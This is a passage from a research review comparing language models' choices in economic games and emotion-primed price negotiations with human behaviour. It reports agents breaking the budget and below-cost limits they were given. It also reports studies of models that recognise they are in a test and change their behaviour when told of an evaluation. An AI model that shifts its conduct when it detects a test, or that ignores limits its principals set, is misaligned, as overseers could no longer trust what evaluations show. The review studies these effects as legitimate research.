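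Paraphrasing does not help when the emotion word itself changes what the model assumes about the situation. Gui and Toubia demonstrated this problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) by asking GPT-4o mini to play a customer looking at one of 40 supermarket products, at prices from zero to twice the usual level. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher figure for what the customer had last paid for the product. It also assumed higher prices for competing products and a later expiry date. In a real pricing experiment, the past price and the competitor's price stay the same whatever price is tested.

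This made the simulated customers behave implausibly. As the price rose, their purchases rose at first and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. In a similar survey of 991 people, purchases fell as the price rose.

A model told "You are angry" may assume that the seller has lied or that the goods are faulty, and either would give even a calm buyer a reason to refuse. Researchers who study people largely avoid this problem by inducing the mood with an unrelated film clip. To check for it in a model, they can ask the model to fill in the missing details of the scenario with and without the emotion label. If the answers differ, the label has changed the model's assumptions about the situation as well as the emotion.

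Specifying those details in the prompt to avoid this problem can cause a new distortion. When Gui and Toubia gave a competitor's price in the Coca-Cola scenario, the simulated customers bought the product only if it cost no more than the competitor's, whereas real shoppers often don't compare prices.

Gui and Toubia prefer to describe the experiment to the model, including the fact that the price is random. In GPT-4o mini, this cut the average error in predicted purchase rates from 53 percentage points to 40, and it reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and over 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, which may explain some of the improvement. The change of role matters in a study of bargaining because an expert's forecast of what an angry buyer would do is not evidence of how the model itself bargains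 when angry.

### Any disturbance would have shifted behaviour

When Gao and colleagues added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" to the prompt, the requests of one small model, Llama 2 7B, moved towards numbers that imply far deeper reasoning than people usually show. If the added sentence had expressed anger, a researcher might have attributed the shift to anger.

An induced emotion might change a model's choices only because any disturbance of similar size would. Studies can test this with a neutral disturbance, such as arithmetic questions before the game or, in studies that alter a model's internal activity, a push in a random direction. If the emotion itself matters, it should change choices more than the neutral disturbance does, and in the same direction as in people. Studies could also compare responses to an opponent's anger and an opponent's guilt, since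 people respond to the two in opposite ways. If a model does the same, it is responding to more than unpleasant text.

### Post-training manners pass for fairness or warmth

An assistant may split $10 equally because post-training rewarded considerate answers. When Gao and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to explain its high requests in the 11–20 game, it cited fairness and said that high requests let the opponent gain more. A generous split from a "happy" model may therefore reflect its default behaviour rather than the emotion.

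The most direct control is to test the base model, the version after pretraining and before post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, measuring how much probability each model gave to the answers people chose. Post-training made models in all three families worse at predicting these answers, by 0.11 standard deviations for ordinary assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but the gap for assistants in the Qwen family grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The experiments range from word recognition to logical reasoning, so the averages may not apply to bargaining.

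Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to see which model in each pair better predicted people's next choices in strategic games. The multi-round games included bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with 10,050 human decisions in all. The table shows how many comparisons each version won.

| Human decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
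|---|---|---|
| Multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| – bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| – bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models matched human behaviour better than base models when there was no history to react to. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model towards behaviour that people approve of, which predicts fairly well what people do in a single textbook decision. Over several rounds, people retaliate and return favours, and the base models captured this better. A one-shot test could therefore make an assistant look human without testing the behaviour in which anger matters most.

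Post-training does not always make models more cooperative when they play a game themselves rather than predict how people will play. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds. They used seven families of small open-weight models, each at three stages: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. In a public goods game that returned half of each contribution to the giver, base models that could see the last forty rounds contributed 57% of the time, while both post-trained versions with the same history contributed about 35% of the time. Averaged across six games, showing models forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models trained on examples, and 11 points in models that also had the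 further training.

In a single public goods decision, models with the further training cooperated about 9 points more than those trained only on examples, but in repeated play the average difference nearly disappeared. So one cannot correct a model's results by subtracting a fixed amount for "assistant warmth".

Base models are also hard to test because they need a rigid answer format to give usable choices, and companies rarely release the base versions of their best-known models. Comparing the emotional condition with a neutral one removes the effect of any habit that influences both equally, but if a model always splits the money evenly, an effect of emotion is hard to detect. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the emotion changes choices in both the base and post-trained versions.

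For some purposes, such as predicting how a company's agent will treat an angry customer, the source of the behaviour doesn't matter. But a psychologist who wants to use an agent in place of people needs to know why it behaves as it does.

### The emotion measure is circular

Researchers often use one model to grade how angry another model's messages are. If both models learned the same stereotype of anger, the grader will find the anger that the prompt asked for, and the study will show only that the two models agree. If the grader also treats a rejected offer as a sign of anger, the finding that angrier models reject more offers is partly true by definition.

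The risk is greater when the grader has to judge what a message expresses than when it has to extract a number. In Einwiller and colleagues' study, each model graded its own answers, but it only had to extract how much money it had kept, which anyone can verify.

A high rate of agreement with human graders can also mislead. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) used GPT 5.6 Sol to find answers in which models mentioned that they might be in a test. They checked 50 answers by hand and agreed with it on 95%. But GPT 5.6 Sol flagged only about 15% of all the answers, so a grader that always said "no" would have agreed with them on about 85% of a random sample.

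The safest measures, such as whether the model accepted the offer and at what price, don't require a grader. Where a study needs ratings of emotion, people who don't know which condition a message came from can provide them. Lin and colleagues also removed emotional words from the options their models chose between, so that a model in an angry condition could not simply pick the angriest-sounding one. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the emotion in their induction texts from writing style alone. Using only features such as the share of verbs and adjectives, it was right 27% of the time, against 17% by chance, so a little of the signal was stylistic. If blind human ratings and the model's choices change together, circular grading is no longer a serious worry.

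### The model recognised the test

A model that recognises that it is in an experiment may behave as the experimenter seems to want. Perrault and Wilder looked for this in a simulated economy where AI agents earn credits for tasks and pay 10 credits a round to keep running. Each agent chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and to another agent. In the ordinary version of the experiment, GLM 5.3 mentioned a test or simulation in 19% of its answers and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. GPT 5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 400 answers across all versions.

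These figures probably understate how often the models recognised the test. In another version, the researchers told the models they were in an evaluation, yet only 46% of GLM's answers and 29% of Claude's mentioned it. An answer that doesn't mention the test is therefore weak evidence that the model treated the situation as real. Perrault and Wilder could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries of the other two models' reasoning, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

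GPT and GLM gave up much less for other agents when the prompt described the evaluation. The same prompt also defined success as the average number of credits a model earned over many runs. Either the new information or the new goal could have made them more selfish, so the result doesn't establish that they cooperate less when a prompt indicates that nothing is at stake.

A cleaner experiment would run the angry and neutral conditions both with and without a mention of a test in the prompt, changing nothing else about the goal or payoffs. If anger lowers the deal rate by about the same amount in both cases, recognition of the test is unlikely to be the cause.

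People in laboratories also know that they are in an experiment, so a model that detects this can still be compared with them. The greater danger is that the model infers the hypothesis, which experimenters usually hide from human participants. Gui and Toubia's remedy of describing the experiment fully to the model is therefore risky in a study of emotion. The description stops the model from supplying its own reason for the buyer's anger, but it may also reveal that the researcher expects angry buyers to walk away.

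## Getting a baseline: choices in economic games without emotion

An emotion effect is measured against how a model plays when the prompt doesn't mention emotion, so this baseline limits what an experiment can find. If a model already cooperates in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas, a happy mood can hardly raise the figure. If it accepts every ultimatum offer, happiness can't reduce its rejections, though sadness could still increase them. Many models' baselines are far from those of people, and they differ just as widely from each other.

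### The early picture of a generous chatbot

The first comparisons suggested that models play like rather kind people. *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024; first circulated in 2023) found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments, and divided money more fairly than people do in the dictator game.

Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a much larger human sample, 88,595 players from MobLab, an online platform for economic games. According to Teo, who reviewed fifteen comparisons of models with people, the chatbots were on average statistically indistinguishable from a random person, and where they differed they were more generous. Mei and colleagues used the Turing test that rewards a model for giving the most common human answer, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

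Both papers tested only one or two models, all from OpenAI. Later work covers dozens, and some of those keep nearly everything for themselves.

### Giving and bargaining

In the dictator game, people give away about 28% of the money on average, while most of the chatbots Einwiller and colleagues tested typically gave half. None of the twelve small open-weight models Bin Tareaf tested came within 5 percentage points of the human average.

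In the ultimatum game, human proposers offer about 40% of the pot. Seven of the models Bin Tareaf tested offered between 47% and 51%, three offered 20–22%, one offered 60%, and one offered 40%, as people do.

People usually offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game, because an ultimatum responder can refuse. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested whether models do the same by asking ten of them to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, 150 times in each condition. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game, and the other five did the reverse. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, kept almost everything in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, and its written reasoning was openly about how little it could offer without being refused.

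Polachek and colleagues took their instructions from the high-stakes experiment in northeast India, so they could compare the models' offers directly with the villagers'. Four models consistently offered more than the villagers, two consistently offered less, and four did one or the other depending on the stakes. But the original experimenters had worded the instructions to encourage low offers, so a model that offered more than the villagers was not necessarily more generous than people usually are. The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, and only one model's offers fell steadily in the same way.

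Nearly all the models offered less when the prompt mentioned that the proposer already had 493 rupees, a detail that made no clear difference to the villagers. Asking the models to decide like a human raised offers in most of them, including some that already offered more than people did. Researchers therefore can't count on this instruction to bring the baseline closer to the human one.

Models vary even more as responders. People reject about 16% of the offers they receive, mostly the low ones. When Bin Tareaf showed models a fixed schedule of offers, three Qwen models switched from rejecting to accepting at 25 or 33 points out of 100, which is close to the human threshold. Mistral accepted only at 50. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, while Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected essentially every offer, even though the schedule went up to an even split. An experiment on anger could not raise Gemma-2's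 already high rejection rate, so the lack of an increase would not be evidence of how the model responds to anger.

### Trust and cooperation in a single game

The most informative comparison is between people and a model that faced the same payoffs. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, adapted the instructions from an earlier experiment with 112 people and ran 50 simulated sessions with GPT-4o. In each game, players chose between only two options at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. In the ultimatum game, the proposer chose between an even split and an uneven one ranging from 60–40 to 85–15.

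| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after the other defected | 6% | 2% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% |
| Trust game: return money | 33% | 95% |
| Ultimatum game: propose the even split | 51% | 96% |
| Ultimatum game: accept the uneven split | 91% | 92% |

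GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Across six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, between 18% and 43% of people cooperated when moving first, with higher rates where cooperation paid better. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94% and 100%. People also expected others to act roughly as they did. When moving first, 30% of people cooperated, and on average people expected 33% of others to do so. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time but expected only 53% of others to.

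Lu and colleagues summarised these choices with a formula that economists use for fairness. Leaving out a small term for moral reasoning ("what if everyone did this?"), it is:

value of an outcome = own payoff − α × (how far one is behind) − β × (how far one is ahead)

The weight α is often called envy, and β guilt. The estimates were 0.16 and 0.24 for people, and 0.04 and 0.61 for GPT-4o. Suppose the first player has cooperated. If the second player also cooperates, both get 65 points. If the second player defects, they get 90 and the first player gets 10, a difference of 80. With the human guilt weight, defecting is worth 90 − 0.24 × 80 = 70.8 to the second player, more than the 65 from cooperating. With GPT-4o's weight, it is worth only 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2. In that version of the game, 31% of people cooperated, while GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time.

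GPT-4o refused the worst split more often than its low envy estimate suggests, since envy is the part of the formula that leads a responder to refuse a bad offer. Offered 15 points against the proposer's 85, it refused 46% of the time, while people refused 19% of the time. Refusing left both players with 10 points, so the responder gave up only 5. At 80–20, GPT-4o refused just 4% of the time. A single pair of weights fitted to all the games doesn't capture this sudden change, and an emotion experiment that used only the 80–20 split would start from a very different baseline than one that used 85–15.

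These figures are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated on the same tasks, though they did accept ultimatum offers.

Other trust games show a similar range. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) scored 25 models on an index of trust and found values from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. People in trust games send about half their money and return about 37% of what they could.

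### What happens over several rounds

Over repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, average human cooperation is usually between 20% and 50%. None of Bin Tareaf's twelve models were in that range over ten rounds. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two at most 7%. A simple learning program that repeats choices that have scored well cooperated in 42% of rounds, so it was more human-like on this measure than any of the language models.

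Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human average of 37% is near the middle of this range, but it comes from one-shot games, while the models mostly played ten rounds. The models also faced different opponents. The larger ones played only against programmed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other, and a player that returns favours will look more cooperative when its partners cooperate.

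It is fairer to compare models by how they respond to their opponent's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2% and 1% of the time, respectively, so its opponents' behaviour does not explain its low overall rate. An angry prompt might make Claude retaliate more or forgive less, but GPT-5 Nano cooperates too rarely for such a prompt to reduce its cooperation much.

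The last round shows whether a player cooperates only to keep the partner cooperating. About 10–20% of people still cooperate in that round. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last round.

In an older experiment, Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with simple programs for ten rounds (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, 2025). GPT-4 never defected against a partner that always cooperated. When the partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. It did much the same when the experimenters changed the labels, the order of the options, the currency and the cover story.

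This looks like resentment, but it also earned GPT-4 more points, because each defection was worth ten points instead of eight once the partner was certain to cooperate. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected in every round. They then told it that the other player might make mistakes, and it began to cooperate again. The same information makes people more forgiving. GPT-4's baseline behaviour therefore included something resembling an angry response, which a sentence with no emotion in it could stop.

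Groups of models also differ from groups of people in how their contributions to a public good change over time. People start by contributing about half of their money, and this falls to about 15% by the tenth round. In Bin Tareaf's version of the game, eight of the eleven models with enough data started close to the human level, but none finished close to it. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed exactly the same in three and fell in one.

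Bin Tareaf also let players pay to punish each other. This raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered the models' final contributions in four of the nine cases that allowed a comparison. The models that spent the most on punishment saw the largest falls. A model can therefore punish as people do but react differently to being punished. This matters for any test of anger in self-play, where the same model both gives and receives the punishment.

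### Coordination and guessing games

In some games the players mainly need to agree. Akata and colleagues used the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn nothing unless they choose the same activity, but each prefers a different one. If both choose football, for example, one gets 10 points and the other 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When paired with a program that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and so coordinated only half the time.

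GPT-4 did better when the experimenters asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. They also tested this with human partners, 195 in each game. The extra step led to more successful coordination, and more participants believed they were playing with a person. A baseline therefore depends on whether the prompt asks for a prediction. An emotion prompt that mentions the other player's feelings might have a similar effect just by drawing attention to the other player.

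Models agree easily when they don't have competing favourites. Bin Tareaf had 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs and propose one of ten names. Groups of people always settle on a shared name in such experiments, and ten of the twelve models did too. Initially, several agreed instantly on the first name in the list. When each copy saw the names in a different order, most of these groups needed 75 to 129 meetings, still far fewer than the 2,076 that a standard simulation takes. The copies probably agreed quickly because they preferred the same names, unlike a group of strangers.

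In the beauty contest, people's first guess is typically about 37. Teo's review cites Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), who found that models guessed closer to the equilibrium of 0 than people did in the original experiments. It also cites Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), who found that people choose lower numbers when they think their opponents are language models. The fair comparison for models playing each other may therefore be people who know they are playing against language models.

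In the 11–20 game, where Gao and colleagues found that most advanced models reasoned less deeply than people, larger models seem to match human answers more closely. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, the smallest Qwen3 model's answers would have to move by nearly six shekels on average to match the human distribution, and the largest model's by about half a shekel. That was the study's closest match to people, but it did not carry over to other games, where the same large model cooperated in 95% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and had stopped contributing to the public good by the end.

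### Capturing how people differ

Most of these figures are averages, and models usually vary less than people do. Saxena and colleagues tested a possible remedy called a decision model, which takes a description of a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They compared ten decision models with eight language models on seven roles from the games that Mei and colleagues used, including dictator, ultimatum proposer and responder, and both sides of the trust game. They sorted the answers into ten equal ranges to make them comparable.

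The four strongest decision models matched the spread of human answers more closely than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons, but the language models were better at matching the most common human answers.

The first result is less impressive when compared with a simple program that gives each of the ten ranges the same probability in every game. The best decision model beat this program by only 2.4% of the width of the scale, and one of the four decision models, Jev, did worse than the program. The language models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, were further from the human distribution than the program was, by roughly 8% to 18% of the scale. Part of the decision models' success may therefore come from spreading their answers widely rather than from predicting who will be generous.

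Developers did not build these decision models to imitate people, and Saxena and colleagues suggest training them on human choices as a next step. Kolluri and colleagues (2025), quoted by Teo, trained a language model on responses from past social science experiments. Its answers matched human distributions 36% better than before the training, and 15% better than GPT-4o's. Such a model would give a more human baseline, but a test of emotion would have to use situations missing from the training data. Otherwise, the test would only measure how well the model had learned the examples.

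### Do models simply retrieve the textbook solution?

Teo offers a general explanation for why models and people play differently. Human play, on this view, is the classical prediction plus a correction, written δ, and model play is the classical prediction alone:

human choice = classical prediction + δ

model choice = classical prediction

The argument is that people can't carry out all the calculations that classical theory requires, so they use shortcuts, and δ is the resulting gap. A language model was trained on textbooks and papers that contain the solutions to famous games, so it can retrieve the answer without calculating, and the human limit doesn't apply. In an unfamiliar game it would have to calculate, and its errors would follow a different pattern from human ones. Teo expects reasoning models to have limits too, set by computing budget rather than working memory or emotion.

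If this is right, we are less likely to find human emotion in a model's choices. Prompts could still produce fair-minded or loss-averse answers, but Teo would also count these as retrieval, in this case of examples of human behaviour.

Models often depart from the classical prediction by more than people do, which is a problem for Teo's equation. The classical prediction for the prisoner's dilemma is no cooperation, so the human cooperation rate of 37% implies a correction of 37 percentage points. GPT-3.5's rate of 65% implies a correction of 65 points, but the equation requires its correction to be zero. Chatbots that give away half their money in the dictator game are also further from the classical prediction than people are. Teo's own review concludes that models are "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging than humans", but in these two games fairer or more cooperative choices are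 further from the Nash equilibrium.

Teo allows the baseline to be something other than a Nash equilibrium, depending on the game. But no standard model of a self-interested player predicts that a dictator will give away half the money. If the baseline can be whatever a language model happens to do, no result could disprove the equation.

Limited calculation also explains generosity poorly. It suits the beauty contest, where each further step of reasoning takes effort. But a dictator who keeps $7 of $10 can see without calculation that keeping all $10 pays more, and a responder who rejects $2 knows that $2 is more than nothing, so both seem to want something besides money.

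Teo proposes four tests of whether a correction has the structure of the human one:

- It should depend on features of the game, such as the stakes, the framing or whether the opponent is identifiable.
- It should be lopsided in the direction that a known human tendency predicts. If people dislike losses, for instance, their choices should lean one way when the game is about gains and the other way when it is about losses.
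- In repeated games, a person's earlier choices should help to predict the next one even after accounting for the state of the game. Teo expects no such effect in models.
- It should stay stable when the experimenter rewords the game in at least five equivalent ways, whereas retrieved answers should change with the wording.

Nobody has run all four tests on the same model, but existing results bear on three of them. GPT-4o's cooperation barely changed with the payoffs, which fits Teo's view that models lack the human pattern, although its refusals rose steeply at the worst split. Evidence from repeated play counts against that view. A model that had retrieved the classical solution to a ten-round prisoner's dilemma would defect from the start, yet GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a friendly partner and kept defecting against one that had defected once. Rewording gives mixed results. GPT-4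 still kept defecting after a single defection when the prompt was reworded, while a change of format alone greatly altered GPT-5.2's cooperation in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. The test for lopsidedness will be hard to apply to any model that gives nearly the same answer every time.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models sometimes retrieve a familiar pattern of play. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Last-round defection is the textbook pattern in the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the model's score.

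Shapira and colleagues propose a more plausible explanation for the generosity, which is that post-training pushes models towards socially approved behaviour. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5 Nano, which also went through post-training, almost never cooperates, unless its developers rewarded quite different behaviour. The classical prediction describes GPT-5 Nano, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fairly well, so Teo's equation may hold for some models but not others.

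A generous baseline makes the effects of emotion harder to interpret. Suppose an angry prompt lowered GPT-4o's cooperation as first mover from 97% to 40%. That fall of 57 percentage points is larger than anger could cause in people, because only 30% of them cooperated in the same game when they were not angry. A researcher who compared only the model's 40% with that 30% would miss this difference and conclude that anger had made the model more human.

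## Instructing a model to act angry, afraid or happy

The simplest way to add emotion to a baseline is to tell the model what it feels, with an emotion prompt such as "you are angry". This works on any model, including those whose inner workings only the developer can see. The results are hard to interpret, though, because a model that follows instructions well will act angry when told to.

Luca and colleagues used emotion prompts on a large scale in *Deal Me Maybe*, where language models haggle over the price of real products.

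### One negotiation from start to finish

Suppose a blender has a retail price of $100 and cost the shop $70. The buyer and the seller both see the retail price and a description of the blender. Only the seller sees the cost, and only the buyer sees the buyer's budget. The prompts tell the buyer to pay as little as possible without exceeding the budget, and the seller to charge as much as possible without going below cost. Except in the neutral condition, each prompt also assigns an emotion.

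The buyer opens by expressing interest and offering a price, perhaps $80. The seller asks for $95, and a separate model extracts that number from the seller's message. The buyer makes a counter-offer, and another model, the judge, reads the latest messages and decides whether the buyer is accepting, rejecting or continuing to negotiate. The seller comes down to $88 and the buyer accepts. If the two sides had reached the maximum number of rounds without the buyer accepting or rejecting, the negotiation would have counted as a deadlock.

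In this invented sale, the buyer gets a 12% discount. The price falls by $12 over two rounds, so the concession slope (the average fall per round) is $6.

Luca and colleagues assigned the buyer and the seller each one of six emotional states (anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral), which makes 36 pairings. The 350 products ranged from a $6 grocery item to a $12.5 million property. The buyer's budget was either 20% above the retail price or 20% below the seller's cost. Each of five models negotiated every combination three times against a copy of itself: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. That made 378,000 negotiations, or 63,000 for each buyer emotion. None of the five was a leading model by the time the paper appeared in August 2026.

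### Deals, discounts and concessions

The table shows how negotiations ended for each buyer emotion, averaged over the models, budgets and seller emotions. The discount figures include only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Rejection | Deadlock | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 10.0% |
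| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 8.0% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% |

Angry buyers almost never bought anything and gave up after about 6 turns on average, compared with 11 for neutral buyers. Happy buyers made nearly twice as many deals as neutral ones. Fearful buyers rejected about as often as neutral buyers but got stuck much more often, in negotiations that lasted about 14 turns.

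Happy buyers made more deals and fearful buyers got larger discounts, which Luca and colleagues see as a trade-off. However, any buyer who accepts only bargains will have a high average discount and few purchases. If failed negotiations count as a saving of zero, happy buyers saved about 2.9% of the retail price per negotiation and fearful buyers about 0.6%. Some of the fearful buyers' discounts also came from sellers who broke their rule against selling below cost. When GPT-4o mini played both sides, sellers charged fearful buyers an average of 4% less than the product had cost them.

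Sellers appeared to concede fastest to angry buyers. The normalised concession slope, which is meant to adjust for the price of the product, was 0.127 with angry buyers, 0.063 with neutral ones and 0.045 with happy ones. These concessions came mostly in negotiations that ended without a sale, since the few angry buyers who bought paid almost exactly the retail price.

The slopes are also less informative than they look. In every condition they equal the average fall in dollars divided by the same figure, about $1.5 million, so a price cut on a house affects them far more than one on a shampoo. Shorter negotiations also produce steeper slopes, because the total fall is divided by fewer rounds. Multiplying each slope by the average negotiation length gives a rough total fall, which is only about a quarter higher with angry buyers than with happy ones.

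Deal rates varied much less with the seller's emotion than with the buyer's, ranging from 5.95% with angry sellers to 17.98% with surprised ones. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that the rules partly explain this difference. Only the buyer can accept or reject, so an angry buyer can end the negotiation, while an angry seller can only hold out for a higher price. Letting the seller make the final decision in half the negotiations would show how much of the difference comes from the emotion and how much from the role.

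### Half the deals were impossible

With the low budget, no price suits both sides. The blender's seller needs at least $70, but the buyer can spend only $56. Luca and colleagues included this condition to test whether the agents would refuse a deal that broke their limits. Half of all negotiations should therefore fail whatever the buyer's emotion, so the overall deal rates understate how often buyers agreed when a deal was possible.

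About 289 of 1,000 negotiations with happy buyers end in a deal. If all of these deals come from the 500 high-budget negotiations, the deal rate among feasible negotiations is 57.8%. The same calculation gives 30.7% for neutral buyers, 26.2% for surprised, 12.7% for sad, 7.0% for fearful and 0.8% for angry.

These figures are upper limits because some agents broke the rules. Any deal made with the low budget must have a price either above that budget or below the seller's cost. In every model, at most 1.8% of negotiations ended in a sale over budget, and at most 2.7% in a sale below cost. Across all buyer emotions, the average deal rate among feasible negotiations was therefore between 13.5% and 22.5%.

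The neutral result is strange even after this correction. A buyer with a budget 20% above the retail price bought the product in less than a third of negotiations. One possible reason is that the prompt gives the buyer the goal of paying as little as possible but not the goal of getting the product, which a human shopper would usually have.

The impossible negotiations do not explain the effect of anger, though. Angry buyers rejected deals in 87% of all negotiations, and the impossible half can account for at most 50 of those percentage points. At least 37 points must come from the feasible half, so angry buyers rejected at least 74% of the deals they could have made.

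Some of these rejections may be the judge's mistakes. Seven people checked part of the data and agreed with the automated labels 72–86% of the time. According to the paper's main text, they checked the emotions in the messages, but according to the appendix, they checked the judge's decisions to accept, reject or continue. If the appendix is right, they disagreed with the judge on at least 14% of the decisions they checked.

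An angry buyer who writes "that price is an insult" may only be haggling, but if the judge reads this as a rejection, the negotiation ends. The judge makes a decision after every reply, so if it had a 5% chance of wrongly ending the negotiation each turn, about 40% of ten-turn negotiations would end by mistake. The checkers agreed with the labels about as often for anger as for the neutral condition, but this doesn't show whether the judge tended to mistake angry haggling for rejection. Reading a sample of the angry negotiations that ended in rejection would answer that.

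### Did the buyers follow an emotion or an order?

The full emotion prompt contained a label such as "Emotion: ANGER", an instruction on how to behave, and an order to show the emotion throughout the conversation. Luca and colleagues based the behavioural instructions on how each emotion typically appears in negotiation, so some of the expected result was already in the prompt. They also ran a version with the emotion but without the additional instructions. The last two columns compare buyers' deal rates under the two versions.

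| Emotion | Behavioural instruction | Full prompt | Emotion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value." | 0.39% | 0.41% |
| Fear | "Protect margins cautiously; avoid risky concessions." | 3.52% | 3.59% |
| Sadness | "Show moderate flexibility while maintaining constraints." | 6.35% | 6.04% |
| Surprise | "Seek clarification when offers or reactions are unexpected." | 13.09% | 11.70% |
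| Happiness | "Maintain a cooperative tone while aiming for strong margins." | 28.91% | 28.87% |
| Neutral | none | 15.33% | 15.21% |

Several of these instructions make sense only for a seller, because buyers don't have margins to protect or receive requests for discounts. The paper lists one instruction for each emotion and describes the same prompt structure for both roles, so buyers seem to have received the same wording as sellers. A buyer told to "reinforce value" might argue for a higher price.

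Leaving out the behavioural instructions made almost no difference to the results, so including them does not seem to be a serious flaw. The angry buyers evidently walked away even without being told to resist discounts. Luca and colleagues ran three of the four prompts in the two-by-two design described earlier. They never gave a model the behavioural instruction without the emotion, so the results don't show what that instruction would have done alone.

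Small differences between the two versions are weak evidence of a real effect. When buyer and seller were both neutral, neither received any emotional text, so the two versions should have been identical. Yet the deal rate was 16.44% in one and 18.70% in the other. With 10,500 negotiations in each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so something else probably changed between the runs. The paper also gives the temperature setting as 0.3 in the main text but 0 in the appendix.

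Even the version without behavioural instructions tells the model how to act. Luca and colleagues don't make clear whether this version kept the instruction to show the emotion. If it did, the model was still explicitly told to act angry for the whole conversation. Otherwise, the label still appeared in the part of the prompt that sets the agent's tone and persona. A model trained to follow such prompts would plausibly treat "Emotion: ANGER" as a role. If it has learned that angry customers storm out, it will do the same as part of that role.

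The experiment shows that the word "anger" is enough to change the choices of all five models, as well as their language. It doesn't show whether the models would become angry without the word, or whether they would play an angry buyer realistically.

### Comparing the angry buyers with people

No people did this task, so the 0.39% deal rate can't be compared with a human one. The general direction of the effect fits the human findings on anger, but its size is much harder to believe. Real customers who are annoyed with a shop often buy the product anyway, because they need it or because looking elsewhere is a nuisance. An angry buyer who refuses at least three-quarters of affordable deals seems exaggerated.

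Yip and Schweinsberg's walkout rates instead measure how people respond to an angry opponent. The closest equivalent in Luca and colleagues' data is a neutral buyer facing an angry seller. These pairs reached a deal in 7.55% of negotiations, compared with 16.44% when both sides were neutral. But the angry sellers were also told to resist discounts, so the lower rate may reflect worse offers rather than the anger itself. A researcher could separate the effects of anger and price by showing neutral buyers identical prices in angry and calm wording.

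The sellers' response to angry buyers looks more human. People tend to concede to an angry opponent and ask for more from a happy one, and the sellers' concession slopes fit this pattern. Like the participants in most early human experiments, the sellers also could not leave the negotiation. But the slopes are weak evidence of a human-like response because they depend so heavily on expensive products and short negotiations.

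Happy buyers also differed from the usual human pattern by winning slightly larger discounts than neutral buyers, 10.1% against 8.6%. If sellers had exploited their good mood, one would expect happy buyers to pay more. However, this comparison covers only completed deals, and the two groups may have completed different kinds of deal.

### Earlier emotion prompts in economic games

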